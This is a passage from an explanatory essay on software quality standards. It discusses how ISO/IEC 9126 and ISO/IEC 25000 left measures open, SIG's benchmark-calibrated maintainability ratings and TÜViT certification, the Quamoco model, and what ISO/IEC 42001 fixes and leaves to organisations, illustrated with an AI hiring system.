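- They found the words "internal" and "external" confusing, because ISO/IEC apply them both to kinds of quality and to kinds of metric, and fixed a meaning of their own.
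- They added categories for matters that buyers care about and the standard omits, such as the licence cost and how many years the supplier has been in the market.
- They brought in a method for arriving at measures, called Goal-Question-Metric. The evaluator starts from a goal, writes down questions that would show whether the product meets it, and then looks for measures that answer the questions.

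They also built a software tool to track it all. Each of these decisions is sensible, but another team could have made different, equally sensible ones, and its quality model would then have had a different structure under the same six headings.

Even after all this work, a score can still depend heavily on the evaluator, as an example from Botella and colleagues shows. They assessed a proposed library of containers, which are ready-made structures for storing data, for the programming language Ada. One measure was the percentage of basic container categories that the library offered. They note that what counts as basic depends on the viewpoint, and that Ada programmers might class graphs, which store networks, as either basic or advanced. A library that offered sequences, maps, sets and trees but no graphs would score 80 percent if graphs were basic and 100 percent if they were not.

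A more favourable case comes from the Dutch navy, where Trienekens, Kusters and Brussel (2010) used the standard to specify quality for warships' combat management software. They took their vocabulary from the standard and set priorities with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare options two at a time to work out how much each one matters. They concluded that developers could deal with quality explicitly in this way, from specification through priorities to metrics. This is good evidence that the standard's design can work inside one organisation willing to put in the effort, but the study didn't test whether a second navy would arrive at comparable figures.

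Most firms seem to have built their own models. For *Quality Models in Practice*, Wagner, Lochmann and colleagues interviewed 25 managers and users of quality models at four companies in Germany (Capgemini sd&m, itestra, SAP and Siemens), who named 31 different models. Company-specific models were the most common kind. Seventeen interviewees used them, and 16 of these 17 combined them with other models, more than two on average. One interviewee described checklists that the company built from ISO 9126 and then adjusted to each project.

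Four interviewees had trouble turning the model into something they could measure, and one complained of "a gap between framework and execution". Another thought the "-ilities" (reliability, usability and so on) were "good for management talk only". When the researchers asked what most needed improvement, "defining practically usable quality models" came first.

The sample was small and weighted towards SAP, where 15 of the 25 interviews took place, and the researchers chose people who were available instead of drawing them at random. The researchers also belonged to a project developing its own quality model, Quamoco, which gave them some reason to find fault with the existing ones. But a later, broader survey had similar results. According to *Operationalised product quality models and assessment* (2016), which presents Quamoco, fewer than 28 percent of the companies in that survey used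 the standard models and 71 percent had developed their own variants.

Wagner and colleagues found that firms made most of their own models by customising standards and laws. Firms often built on ISO/IEC 9126 in this way, so these figures do not show a plain rejection of the standard. The figures also do not prove that poorly defined measures drove firms away, because firms already preferred their own methods when the standard was two years old. In a 1993 postal survey that Wagner and colleagues cite, 41 percent of respondents had no formal method of quality assurance, and 55 percent of the rest used their own. Because the standard left the measures open, firms had no reason to stop using their own methods. An outsider who read that two firms had "used ISO 9126" would have learned mainly that their checklists had similar headings.

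### What the successor standards changed

ISO/IEC replaced the standard with a larger family, the ISO/IEC 25000 series, which also has extensions for newer technologies such as cloud services and AI. Four documents do most of the work that ISO/IEC 9126 and its companion series did for software:

- ISO/IEC 25010 contains the quality model.
- ISO/IEC 25021 covers the base measures, which the series calls quality measure elements.
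- ISO/IEC 25023 contains the formulas for product quality.
- ISO/IEC 25040 deals with the evaluation process.

The model now has nine characteristics instead of six, and 40 subcharacteristics instead of the 27 in ISO/IEC 9126. In 2011 the committee made security a characteristic in its own right and added compatibility, and in 2023 it added safety. Some subcharacteristics also have new names, such as "faultlessness" for what was "maturity". More precise names may help people agree, but Vetrò and colleagues expected slightly less agreement under the 2011 model because it had more subcharacteristics to choose from. If they were right, the 2023 edition will not have improved agreement.

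*Operationalised product quality models and assessment* criticises ISO/IEC 25010 for still lacking detailed measures. Those measures are in ISO/IEC 25023, and its draft revision from January 2026 lists about 130 of them. ISO/IEC mark each one as highly recommended, recommended or for use at the user's discretion. The last grade means that the measure's reliability is unknown, which is useful for a buyer to know. Seventeen measures have this grade, including the share of user interfaces that motivate people to engage with the product.

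The draft is less satisfactory on what to count. An annex summarising the most common base measures describes the number of functions as the count of all functions that satisfy the condition in the specific definition. The functions may be required, implemented, tested, essential or optional, or any combination of these. For fuller descriptions, the annex refers readers to ISO/IEC 25021, which ISO/IEC say provides a format and "some examples". A note adds that testers can use the international standard on functional size to identify functions. The three testers of the library catalogue would have a common basis for their count if they all used that standard, but the note makes it optional.

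"Failure" is better defined. The draft adopts the terms of ISO/IEC 25000, whose 2005 edition has the broader definition, under which a product also fails when it performs outside previously specified limits. Late responses therefore count as failures, but each organisation specifies its own limit for what is late. With a limit of half a second, the product in the 900-hour trial might have six failures and an average of 150 hours between them. With a limit of five seconds, the four late responses might no longer be failures, and the average would be 450 hours. ISO/IEC nevertheless note in the draft that the mean time between failures "can be used to compare the reliabilities of different systems". Such comparisons are valid only if the organisations have agreed on the limits and on the conditions of the trial, because otherwise the same product could appear three times as reliable under one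 organisation's limit as under another's.

ISO/IEC now say more clearly what testers should write down. Anyone who reports a program's size should explain how they treated comments and other non-executable lines. That explanation would have exposed the difference between the two fault counts in the previous section. Anyone who uses functional size to put products on the same scale needs to measure them all by the same method and for the same purpose. Both pieces of advice would make results easier to check and compare, but they are in an annex that is for information only, so an organisation can ignore them and still conform.

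Adopters may still change the formulas if they give a rationale. For example, ISO/IEC suggest that an organisation could limit the fault resolution rate, which is the share of detected faults that developers have resolved, to faults that users detected. Suppose a firm has resolved 95 of 100 faults overall, but only 15 of the 20 that users detected. Counting only those 20 faults would lower its rate from 0.95 to 0.75 under the same name, and readers would need the rationale to know why.

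Common measures had not emerged from the market either. Arvanitou (2017) reviewed research on software metrics and found no widely accepted set for assessing a quality attribute across all phases of development. This was partly because no set suits every phase and partly because some quality attributes have no metrics at all.

The 2026 draft still sets no target values. In its notes, ISO/IEC describe an accuracy above 0.9 as generally high and sustained processor use above 90 percent as a possible sign of strain, but add that both depend on the context. For some measures, the organisation has to supply a value before it can calculate the result. For example, one measure is the share of software modules whose complexity is acceptable, and each project or organisation decides what is acceptable.

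The new safety measures even let users replace ISO/IEC's seven-point scale for rating risk with their own. To find the maximum level of safety risk, an evaluator rates the probability and impact of each risk, multiplies the two ratings and reports the highest product. A firm that rates both on seven points and a firm that rates both on five could each report a maximum of 20, but the first firm's score would be out of 49, near the middle of its range, and the second's would be out of 25, near the top.

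## How maintainability became something a third party could certify

Most adopters filled in the open parts of ISO/IEC 9126 for their own products. The Software Improvement Group (SIG), an Amsterdam consultancy that assesses other companies' software, filled them in once for all its clients, but only for maintainability, the characteristic that covers how well people can modify a product. SIG chose the measures, wrote the measurement procedure and decided which results were good or bad. By 2009 a German certification body, TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT), was issuing certificates that relied on SIG's ratings.

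### Why SIG did not use the existing measures

ISO/IEC 9126 had 25 measures for maintainability, 16 external and 9 internal. In *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (2007), Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser explained why SIG did not use them. Many measure how long maintenance staff take to do their work, for example to correct a fault once they have diagnosed it. A buyer can't wait for a year of repairs to find out whether a product will be expensive to change if the contract has to be signed first, and slow repairs may be the fault of the staff. Other measures compare the product with its specification, which may itself be wrong or out of date. Heitlager and colleagues wanted measures that anyone could take from the source code alone.

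One such measure existed, the Maintainability Index, which Paul Oman and colleagues had proposed in the 1990s:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(HV) − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln(LOC) + 50 sin(√(2.46 × COM))

HV is the Halstead Volume, which depends on how many operators (such as a plus sign) and operands (the values they act on) the code contains. CC is the average cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Code without decisions has a value of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. LOC is the average number of lines per module, and COM, which is optional, is the percentage of comment lines. A higher index means more maintainable software. Oman's team had measured several systems, asked the engineers who maintained them for their opinions, and fitted a curve to the answers.

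SIG used the index for four years, alongside other measures, and ran into several problems. The average complexity hides the code that causes the trouble. If 99 pieces of code have a complexity of 1 and the hundredth has 101, the average is 2, which looks excellent. The Halstead Volume, like many of the counts in ISO/IEC 9126, lacks a precise definition, since nobody has agreed on what an operator is in a language such as Java. The number of comment lines had no relation to maintainability, and the comments were often old code that a programmer had switched off.

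SIG's clients also disliked the formula. The only explanation anyone could give them for multiplying complexity by 0.23 or taking a sine was that the curve fitted the data. A developer who got a low score couldn't tell what to change, and tended to dismiss the index.

### The 2007 model

SIG wanted measures that worked for any programming language, were easy to compute and explain, and pointed to the cause of a bad result. Heitlager and colleagues chose five properties of source code and linked each to the ISO/IEC 9126 subcharacteristics it influences most. A unit in this model is the smallest piece of code that someone can run and test separately, such as a Java method.

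| Property | Measure | Subcharacteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Lines of code without comments and blank lines, converted into person-years of work | Analysability |
| Complexity per unit | Cyclomatic complexity of each unit | Changeability, testability |
| Duplication | Share of code in blocks of at least six lines that occur more than once | Analysability, changeability |
| Unit size | Lines of code in each unit | Analysability, testability |
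| Unit testing | Share of the code that the developers' automatic tests run | Analysability, stability, testability |

SIG converted lines of code into person-years because a line provides more functionality in some languages than in others. Using a published productivity table, SIG equated 80 person-years with about 655,000 lines of Java or 1.31 million lines of COBOL.

Each property then receives one of five ratings, from ++ to −−. For three of the properties, the evaluator only has to look up the result:

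| Rating | Volume (person-years) | Volume in Java (thousands of lines) | Duplication | Unit test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | 0 to 8 | 0 to 66 | 0 to 3% | 95 to 100% |
| + | 8 to 30 | 66 to 246 | 3 to 5% | 80 to 95% |
| o | 30 to 80 | 246 to 655 | 5 to 10% | 60 to 80% |
| − | 80 to 160 | 655 to 1,310 | 10 to 20% | 20 to 60% |
| −− | Over 160 | Over 1,310 | Over 20% | 0 to 20% |

Complexity takes two steps, which avoid the problem with averages. The evaluator first sorts the units into risk categories: low for a complexity of 1 to 10, moderate for 11 to 20, high for 21 to 50 and very high for anything above 50. These categories came from the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre. The evaluator then works out what share of all the lines of code falls into each category. To earn a rating, a system has to stay within all three of its maximums:

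| Rating | Moderate risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| + | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| o | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| − | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| −− | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A unit with a complexity of 101 now shows up as very high risk no matter how many simple units surround it. Heitlager and colleagues treat unit size in the same way but do not give its boundaries. They based the complexity boundaries on experience and found that the resulting categories matched expert opinion.

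To rate a subcharacteristic, the evaluator averages the ratings of the properties linked to it. The weights are equal by default, though SIG could change them where it saw fit. Al-Kilidar and colleagues had complained that ISO/IEC 9126 gave no guidance on weighting or combining measures. Heitlager and colleagues agreed and offered these rules as a remedy.

### Rating the library's catalogue

Suppose the library's catalogue is 120,000 lines of Java, which earns a + for volume. Fifteen percent of the code is moderately risky, 12 percent is high risk and 2 percent is very high risk. The moderate share is low enough for a ++, but the other two lower the complexity rating to −. Duplication is 12 percent, which earns a −, and the tests cover 70 percent of the code, which earns an o. Unit size has no printed table, so suppose it also earns an o.

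If −− counts as 1 and ++ as 5, the averages are:

- Analysability: (4 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3, or o
- Changeability: (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, or −
- Stability: 3, or o
- Testability: (2 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2.67, which rounds to o

The average of these four is also 2.67, so the catalogue's overall rating is o. Heitlager and colleagues thought the overall figure added little, because the four separate ratings are easier to trace to a cause. The supplier can see that changeability is poor because of complex units and duplicated code, and SIG can list the worst examples of each. If the library expects to ask for many changes, the − for changeability matters more than the overall o.

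The test coverage measure is the easiest to game. A developer can raise the rating by writing tests that run a lot of code without checking whether it does the right thing. SIG therefore also counted the test statements that check a result, but it had no fixed ratings for this count.

### Boundaries from a benchmark of real systems

The ratings in 2007 depended on SIG's judgement of how much duplication or complexity was too much. SIG later derived these thresholds from systems it had measured. Baggen, Correia and colleagues (2011), in *Standardized code quality benchmarking for improving software maintainability*, argue that such ratings are arbitrary unless one can compare them with those of other systems. By then SIG had also dropped unit testing from the model and added two properties, the number of parameters each unit takes and the number of calls each module receives from elsewhere.

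The calibration has two stages. Alves, Ypma and Visser, in *Deriving Metric Thresholds from Benchmark Data*, describe the first, which sets the risk categories. They used 100 systems in Java and C#, with about 12 million lines of code in total:

1. Record the complexity and the number of lines of every unit.
2. Express each unit's lines as a percentage of its own system, so that a large system doesn't count for more than a small one.
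3. For each value of complexity, add up the percentages within each system and average them over all 100 systems.
4. Put the code in order from the simplest to the most complex, and read off the complexity reached at 70, 80 and 90 percent of the code.

The categories' new upper limits were 6, 8 and 14 (one passage has 15), compared with 10, 20 and 50 in the 2007 model. A unit with a complexity of 17 went from moderate to very high risk because it belonged to the most complex tenth of the code in the benchmark. Alves and colleagues used the new categories to compare four file-sharing programs and found that 48 percent of the code in Vuze was at moderate risk or worse, compared with 22 percent in LimeWire.

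In the second stage, SIG adjusts the boundaries between ratings until, on each property, 5 percent of the benchmark systems get the lowest rating, 30 percent get each of the three middle ratings, and 5 percent get the highest. SIG could have picked another spread, but chose this one so that only very good systems would get the highest rating. The ratings now ran from one to five stars, with fractional values in between. Under the boundaries in the table above, a system with 12 percent duplication would get 2.3 stars and one with 19 percent would get 1.6, though both would have been rated − before.

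An earlier short paper by Baggen, Schill and Visser, also titled *Standardized Code Quality Benchmarking for Improving Software Maintainability*, reports that the benchmark contained over 500 evaluations in February 2010. These covered only around 200 systems, because SIG counts each programming language within a system as a separate evaluation. Most of the systems were proprietary. For the calibration, SIG selects systems from the past decade in modern languages and removes outliers by hand. It repeats the calibration at least once a year with an updated set.

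SIG calls all of these boundaries thresholds. Crossing one changes a product's star rating but does not oblige anyone to act. The rating also does not determine whether anyone should accept the product, so somebody had to set a target value for that.

### The certificate

TÜViT set the threshold for certification at two stars or more on every subcharacteristic and three or more overall. The applicant must also describe at least the top-level components of the system. The library's catalogue would just pass if the later model gave it the same averages as the 2007 tables did, because its overall average of 2.67 rounds up to three stars and its worst subcharacteristic has two.

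Three stars is not a very demanding target. By design, 65 percent of the benchmark systems get at least three stars on any one property. Averages over several properties tend to be closer to the middle, so the share with at least three stars overall is probably higher. To the extent that the benchmark represents the market, the certificate mainly separates a product from roughly the worst third.

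The measurement procedure is much stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 9126. As Baggen and colleagues describe it, the laboratory first receives the source code over a secure connection and calculates a checksum, a short code that will later show whether someone has altered the files. It then records which files it includes, which it leaves out and why. Software takes all the measurements, and the laboratory compares the results with the boundaries to get the ratings.

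SIG's laboratory follows ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It has to separate the role of the evaluator, who runs the tools and writes the report, from that of the quality officer, who checks the evaluator's work. TÜViT formally recognised the laboratory for this scheme and publishes the certificates in an online register. Each certificate and report records the versions of the quality model and the tools, so that someone can repeat an old evaluation with the old settings.

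Once the evaluator has fixed the scope, little is left to interpret. Two evaluators with the same files and the same version of the model should give the same star rating. Testers using ISO/IEC 9126 had to decide what counted as a "function", so it was far from certain that their results would match.

### Whether higher ratings go with faster repairs

A repeatable rating can still fail to reflect maintainability, so SIG's researchers tested whether products with better ratings were easier to maintain. They compared the ratings of ten open-source systems, such as the web server Tomcat, at various points in each system's history with how long reported issues then stayed open. In the original study, overall maintainability had a correlation of 0.64 with the speed of resolving defects and 0.53 with the speed of resolving enhancement requests, meaning requests for new or improved features. Baggen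 and colleagues add that issues were resolved three times as fast in four-star systems as in two-star systems.

These are respectable correlations, but they don't show that better code caused the faster repairs, since a well-run project may have both. The time an issue stays open also includes the time before anyone starts work on it. The 120 snapshots came from only ten systems, and successive versions of one system resemble each other.

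Wijnmaalen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Relation between Software Maintainability and Issue Resolution Time*, repeated the study with the 2018 version of the model. They rated the same ten systems again and reused the original data on issues. The table gives some of the correlations with resolution speed:

| Rating | Original study | 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall maintainability, defects | 0.64 | 0.33 |
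| Overall maintainability, enhancements | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Unit complexity, defects | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Duplication, defects | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Module coupling, defects | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Modularity, defects | Not in the model | −0.30 |

Most of the older properties predicted repair speed about as well as before, but the overall rating predicted it much less well. Wijnmaalen and colleagues think the main cause was modularity, a subcharacteristic that ISO/IEC 25010 had added to maintainability in 2011. To cover it, SIG introduced two new properties that describe how a system divides into components. In their study, systems with better modularity ratings resolved defects more slowly. The researchers suspect that the way SIG measures modularity may be at fault. If so, SIG made its overall rating a worse predictor when it updated its model to match the categories in ISO/IEC 25010.

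The researchers doing the replication also had to draw up new lists of which files to measure, because nobody had kept the originals. Their version of WebKit, the software behind several web browsers, had about 426,000 lines instead of 1.26 million, and they could not find out why. Dennis Bijlsma, who had done much of the original work and co-wrote the replication, could only confirm that the new lists looked roughly right. WebKit contributed just one of the 120 snapshots, so it can't explain much of the drop. But the laboratory needs to record which files it measures, because even SIG's own people could not repeat a measurement exactly without that record.

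The ratings seem to contain some information about how easily people can maintain a product, but neither study tested whether three stars is the right pass mark.

### A target that moves every year

Because SIG recalibrates the model every year, a product can lose stars without any change to its code. To earn a four-star certificate in 2017, a product could have at most 24.3 percent of its code in units with a complexity above 5. Wijnmaalen and colleagues report that the limit was 21.1 percent in 2018, so a product at 23 percent would have met it in 2017 but not in 2018. Eight of the ten systems in their study scored lower under the 2018 model than they had originally, mostly because the limits had tightened. Yearly changes are usually small. When SIG tried out the January 2010 recalibration on 25 systems, the average difference was 0.17 stars, although one system lost 0.56.

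SIG moves the boundaries so that ratings reflect the current state of the art. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether a product is better than most of its competitors. It is less useful for judging whether maintenance will be affordable, because a three-star product in a market where most products are poor could still be very hard to change. Recording the model version at least keeps people from treating certificates from different years as equivalent.

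Outsiders also can't check the benchmark itself, because SIG doesn't share its measurements of individual systems. They have to trust that the boundaries divide the industry in the stated proportions. SIG does publish the year's limits in its guidance for producers, so a supplier can measure its own code against them, and Alves and colleagues published the method for deriving the risk categories.

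If companies call in SIG mainly when their software is in trouble, the benchmark might be biased and the standard too lenient. Baggen and colleagues reply that the benchmark also contains systems from routine monitoring, certification requests and open-source projects, and that SIG checks for differences between these groups at every calibration. The check is sensible, but it can't detect how SIG's clients differ from companies that never hire SIG.

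### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

SIG sells advice on maintainability, owns the criteria jointly with the certification body and runs the laboratory that applies them. KAS BANK, a Dutch financial firm, paid SIG to monitor its new software during development, and one of its systems then received a four-star certificate in April 2009. One system the bank built with monitoring had 2 defects and needed under 20 hours of repairs, while one of comparable functional size built without monitoring had 25 defects and needed 500 hours. But this compares only two systems and was not a controlled experiment.

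SIG has a conflict of interest because it advises the clients it grades. The automatic measurements limit how far it could favour a client, and the quality officer, who also works for SIG, provides a second check. The certification body provides the outside check, which relies on SIG's evaluation report.

SIG's laboratory is the only one on TÜV NORD's *List of Recognized Evaluation Bodies* that uses SIG's criteria, and TÜViT (2024) licensed it for this work until May 2027. The only other laboratory on the list belongs to TIOBE, a Dutch company with a different set of criteria. If a second laboratory evaluated the same products using SIG's criteria, people could see whether independent evaluators reach the same result.

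TIOBE's scheme shows how much still depends on who chooses the measures. It also leads to TÜViT's Trusted Product Maintainability certificate, which T-Systems, a German IT company, received for its product Mobilithek (TÜViT, 2024). The criteria cover complexity, duplication, compiler warnings, compliance with coding standards and "fan out", which is roughly how many other parts of the program each part uses. TIOBE scores each property on an absolute scale from 0 to 100 percent and averages the five scores. To pass, a product must reach level C, which starts at 70 percent. A buyer can't tell whether a four-star product is more maintainable than a level C product, even though their certificates have the same name and issuer.

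The newest SIG criteria on a published certificate are version 16.0, from September 2024. TÜV NORD CERT (2025), which now issues the certificates, applied them to payment software from the Greek telephone company COSMOTE and awarded it four stars. The German version of the certificate shows that TÜV NORD CERT runs the scheme outside its accredited work, so no accreditation body has confirmed its competence to run it. In August 2026, TÜV NORD's *List of maintainable IT products* contained nine certificates, including the one under TIOBE's criteria, and only COSMOTE's was still valid. The list leaves out customers who did not agree to publication, so the total may be higher, but public certification seems to have remained uncommon.

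The scheme also covers only maintainability. A product with five stars could still lose its users' data, and SIG recommends combining the certificate with other checks. Maintainability suits such a scheme unusually well because an evaluator can assess much of it by reading the code, without running the product or knowing who will use it.

### Quamoco's adaptable model

Quamoco, the German project from the previous section, tried to cover much more of software quality and to let each user adapt the result. Its partners spent three years and 558 person-months on it. The base model, which users can apply unchanged to Java and C# programs, contains 526 measures and links them to the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010.

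*The Quamoco Product Quality Modelling and Assessment Approach* (Wagner, Lochmann and colleagues, 2012) gives an example using a measure that counts one kind of mistake in Java code, testing whether something equals the special value "not a number". This is a mistake because nothing in Java equals that value, not even the value itself. Version 6 of the Java platform had 6 of these mistakes in about 2.76 million lines, or 2.17 per million. In the benchmark, the boundaries for this measure were 0, which scores 1, and 8.5 per million, which scores 0, so the platform scores 1 − 2.17/8.5, or about 0.74. The model multiplies this score by a weight, adds the weighted scores of related measures, and repeats the process at each higher level until it has a single score for the product, which it converts to a German school grade from 1 (best) to 6.

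Like SIG, the project took its boundaries from a benchmark. It used over 100 systems, nearly all open source, so outsiders can repeat the calibration. Users can also change the model. According to *Operationalised product quality models and assessment*, a user states the purpose of the evaluation, and a software tool removes the parts that don't serve it and lists what still needs adjusting. The tool also records each change and the reason for it. This improves on ISO/IEC 9126, which only permits adaptation, because a reviewer can see what a company changed. But two companies that adapt the model differently can no longer compare their grades, whereas SIG's clients can.

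Despite this effort, coverage was uneven. The base model has 146 measurable or structural factors that affect maintainability, 17 for security and none for usability or compatibility. Nearly all of its measures come from tools that analyse code without running it, and such tools reveal little about how a product behaves in use.

The project checked the model against expert opinion. Nine experienced Java programmers had ranked five open-source products for an earlier exercise, and the model ranked the products in the same order except for two adjacent ones, which were swapped. The rank correlation was 0.9. (The conference paper has 0.975 because it treats those two products as tied.) The results were weaker for five parts of one company's business software, which a single expert had ranked. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 for maintainability and 0.32 for overall quality,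 and neither was statistically significant.

Eight practitioners also tried the model on systems they worked with. They found it easy to use and strongly agreed that its definition of quality was more transparent than ISO/IEC's, but they were undecided about whether its results were valid. By its own account, the project had not conclusively shown that the base model was valid.

A version for embedded software, which runs inside machines, had a different problem. The model ranked three industrial products in the same order as an expert who knew them well, but it was much more generous to the two weaker ones. On a scale where 1 is best, the expert gave the products grades of 1, 3 and 5, and the model gave them 1.2, 1.8 and 3.1. A buyer who required a grade of 4 or better would have accepted all three products on the model's grades but rejected one on the expert's.

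## What AI management and quality standards fix and leave open

Nobody could certify maintainability under ISO/IEC 9126 until SIG and TÜViT set the same measures, procedure and pass mark for every applicant. Certification bodies issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, without common measures or a common pass mark, because each organisation sets its own. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the 2023 international text. It has ten clauses over 16 pages, followed by a list of 38 controls (policies, processes and other arrangements that maintain or change a risk) and 25 pages of guidance on them.

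Suppose a firm sells an AI system that reads job applications and picks applicants for interview, and the firm wants a certificate.

### Risk criteria and risk assessment

The firm must set AI risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. These criteria would include any target value for risk, which the firm alone decides. For example, it might accept a system that wrongly turns away 5 percent of suitable applicants, or one that turns away 20 percent. A note refers the firm to two other standards for advice on how much risk to take, but ISO/IEC set no limit.

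The firm also has some say in what counts as a risk. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, so losing a customer and rejecting someone unfairly both count as risks. According to another note, each organisation has to adopt "a vision of risk" that suits its context. The assessment must still cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, though the firm may give its own sales a lot of weight.

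The steps of the assessment are fixed. The firm identifies its risks and works out what would happen if they occurred and, where applicable, how likely that is. It then gives each risk a level, compares the levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. ISO/IEC supply no scale for the levels, so one firm can rate its risks from 1 to 25 while another rates them low, medium or high.

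The firm must design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". Because every organisation designs its own process, "comparable" can only mean comparable with the firm's own earlier results. The requirement is still stronger than Annex A.4 of ISO/IEC 9126, which only recommended that measures be reproducible. If the firm rated the same risk "low" in March and "high" in April and nothing had changed in between, an auditor could cite this requirement.

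### Controls and the statement of applicability

Next, the firm decides how to treat the risks. It chooses the controls it considers necessary and compares them with the 38 in the standard to check for omissions. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the firm's reasons for including or excluding controls.

Many of the controls require an organisation to define something and write it down. It must, for example, define its data quality requirements and make sure that its data meet them. ISO/IEC define data quality as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", so an organisation with low requirements can have high-quality data by definition. Response time adequacy, the measure on which the slower library catalogue got a perfect score, had the same weakness. A few controls do contain a fixed minimum. The organisation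 can decide when to log events, but must log them at least while the system is in use.

An organisation may exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it. The organisation sets the criteria for that assessment itself, so lenient criteria can shorten the list of controls. If the firm has decided that unfair rejections are a tolerable risk, it could use that decision to justify leaving out the control that gives people a way to report harm. An auditor might find the reasoning poor, but ISO/IEC provide no test for judging it.

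ISO/IEC 9126 also let adopters leave things out if they gave reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, since an organisation has to go through the whole list of controls, and designated managers have to approve both the treatment plan and the risks that remain. An auditor can find out who accepted those risks and when. The guidance on the controls is much looser. An organisation must consider it but may change or replace it without recording why.

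### Impact assessment and AI objectives

The firm must also assess how its system could affect individuals, groups and societies, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The assessment has to take the social setting and applicable jurisdictions into account, and the firm must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. The guidance lists possible areas to look at, such as fairness, privacy, financial consequences and human rights, but the firm decides how serious an impact is. It also largely decides who sees the result, because ISO/IEC say only that an organisation "can" make it available, where appropriate, to the parties it considers relevant.

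*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis*, by the British certification body ISOQAR, advises clients to compare the results with "the established thresholds" and draw up an action plan if the results do not meet them. The thresholds therefore serve as triggers for action rather than acceptance criteria. Clients have to set them first, because neither ISOQAR nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides any values.

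AI objectives come closest to the target values of a product standard. The firm must document and monitor them and keep them consistent with its AI policy. They must also be "measurable (if practicable)". For each objective, the firm has to plan who will be responsible, when the work will be finished and how to evaluate the results. An objective could be as exact as "turn away at most 5 percent of suitable applicants" or, if the firm can argue that measurement isn't practicable, as vague as "treat applicants with respect".

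An annex lists 11 possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and maintainability. They resemble the characteristics in ISO/IEC 9126, but they are optional, and some descriptions hardly define the term. Under fairness, for example, ISO/IEC say only that the inappropriate use of automated decisions can be unfair to specific people or groups.

Two firms can therefore adopt fairness as an objective and mean incompatible things by it. One might want the system to pick the same share of younger and older applicants, and the other the same share of the *suitable* applicants in each group. Suppose that 40 of 100 younger applicants and 60 of 100 older ones are suitable, and the system picks exactly those 100 people. It meets the second objective but not the first.

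### Monitoring and measurement

The clause on measurement is short. The organisation determines what it needs to measure, by which methods and when, and when it will analyse the results. The methods must "ensure valid results", and the organisation must keep evidence of what it found. ISO/IEC 9126 offered more than 250 formulas at this point. ISO/IEC 42001 offers a few examples in its guidance, such as error rates, processing time and the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort things into categories:

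F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of suitable applicants the firm's system picks, FP is the number of unsuitable applicants it picks, and FN is the number of suitable applicants it rejects. A perfect system scores 1.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. One version of the system picks 160 of them and 40 unsuitable ones, which gives 320/400, or 0.8. A second version picks 190 suitable applicants and 85 unsuitable ones, which gives 380/475, also 0.8. Both versions meet a target value of 0.8, although the first rejects 40 suitable applicants and the second only 10. Applicants would presumably prefer the second version, but an employer with little time for interviews might prefer the first.

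The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives fairly good advice on choosing a measure and a target value. An organisation should choose F1 only after assessing the impact of both false positives and false negatives. To set an acceptable value, it should consider what experts recommend, what interested parties expect and how well people do the same job without AI. A firm that follows this advice will probably set a defensible target, but another firm that follows it just as carefully may choose a different measure and value.

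The guidance is weaker on what should happen when a system misses its target. The organisation should reconsider or manage several things, including the system's performance requirements. Changing the requirements is sometimes right, since a target can turn out to be unrealistic, but ISO/IEC 14598 had evaluators set their levels before measuring to discourage such changes. The organisation must control changes to the documents that the standard requires, so an auditor who can see the old versions may notice that it lowered the target from 0.85 to 0.78 a week after the test.

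### A standard for organisations

The comparison with ISO/IEC 9126 fails in one important respect, because that standard described products, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation. Even if ISO/IEC 42001 fixed every measure, a certificate would still cover only how the organisation runs its AI work.

Some of the trouble with ISO/IEC 9126 may therefore not carry over to AI management standards. Testers could easily disagree about how many functions a library catalogue had. Two auditors are less likely to disagree about whether a firm has written risk criteria, held its planned reviews and kept its records. But the same difficulty arises when the firm measures its AI system, and the standard gives it less help with this than ISO/IEC 9126 gave its adopters.

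ISO/IEC 42001 is also more demanding than ISO/IEC 9126 about measurement. A specification could conform to ISO/IEC 9126 without any measures, but an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 has to decide what to measure, set its own targets and criteria for acceptable risk, and show evidence of the results.

The organisation also decides which parts of itself the standard covers. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group concerned with AI quality, this could be a single department of a larger company. One of ISOQAR's sample scope statements covers an AI management system for a platform that checks and reports sales and marketing data and is used only by managers of the sales and marketing teams. The statement also cites "Statement of Applicability Revision 3". A customer who reads a certificate with this statement can't tell which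 controls apply unless the company shows them that revision.

### Risk guidance from ISO/IEC and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable level of risk, and neither does the guidance on AI risk management it refers to, ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023. According to its entry in the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clauses of ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and adds advice on AI where needed. Under ISO 31000, the organisation itself decides how much risk it is willing to take, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks.

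ISO states that any organisation can customise the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 to its context. The standard helps with the categories because it describes possible objectives and sources of risk in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001. But it is guidance, so an organisation cannot fail to conform to it the way it can fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

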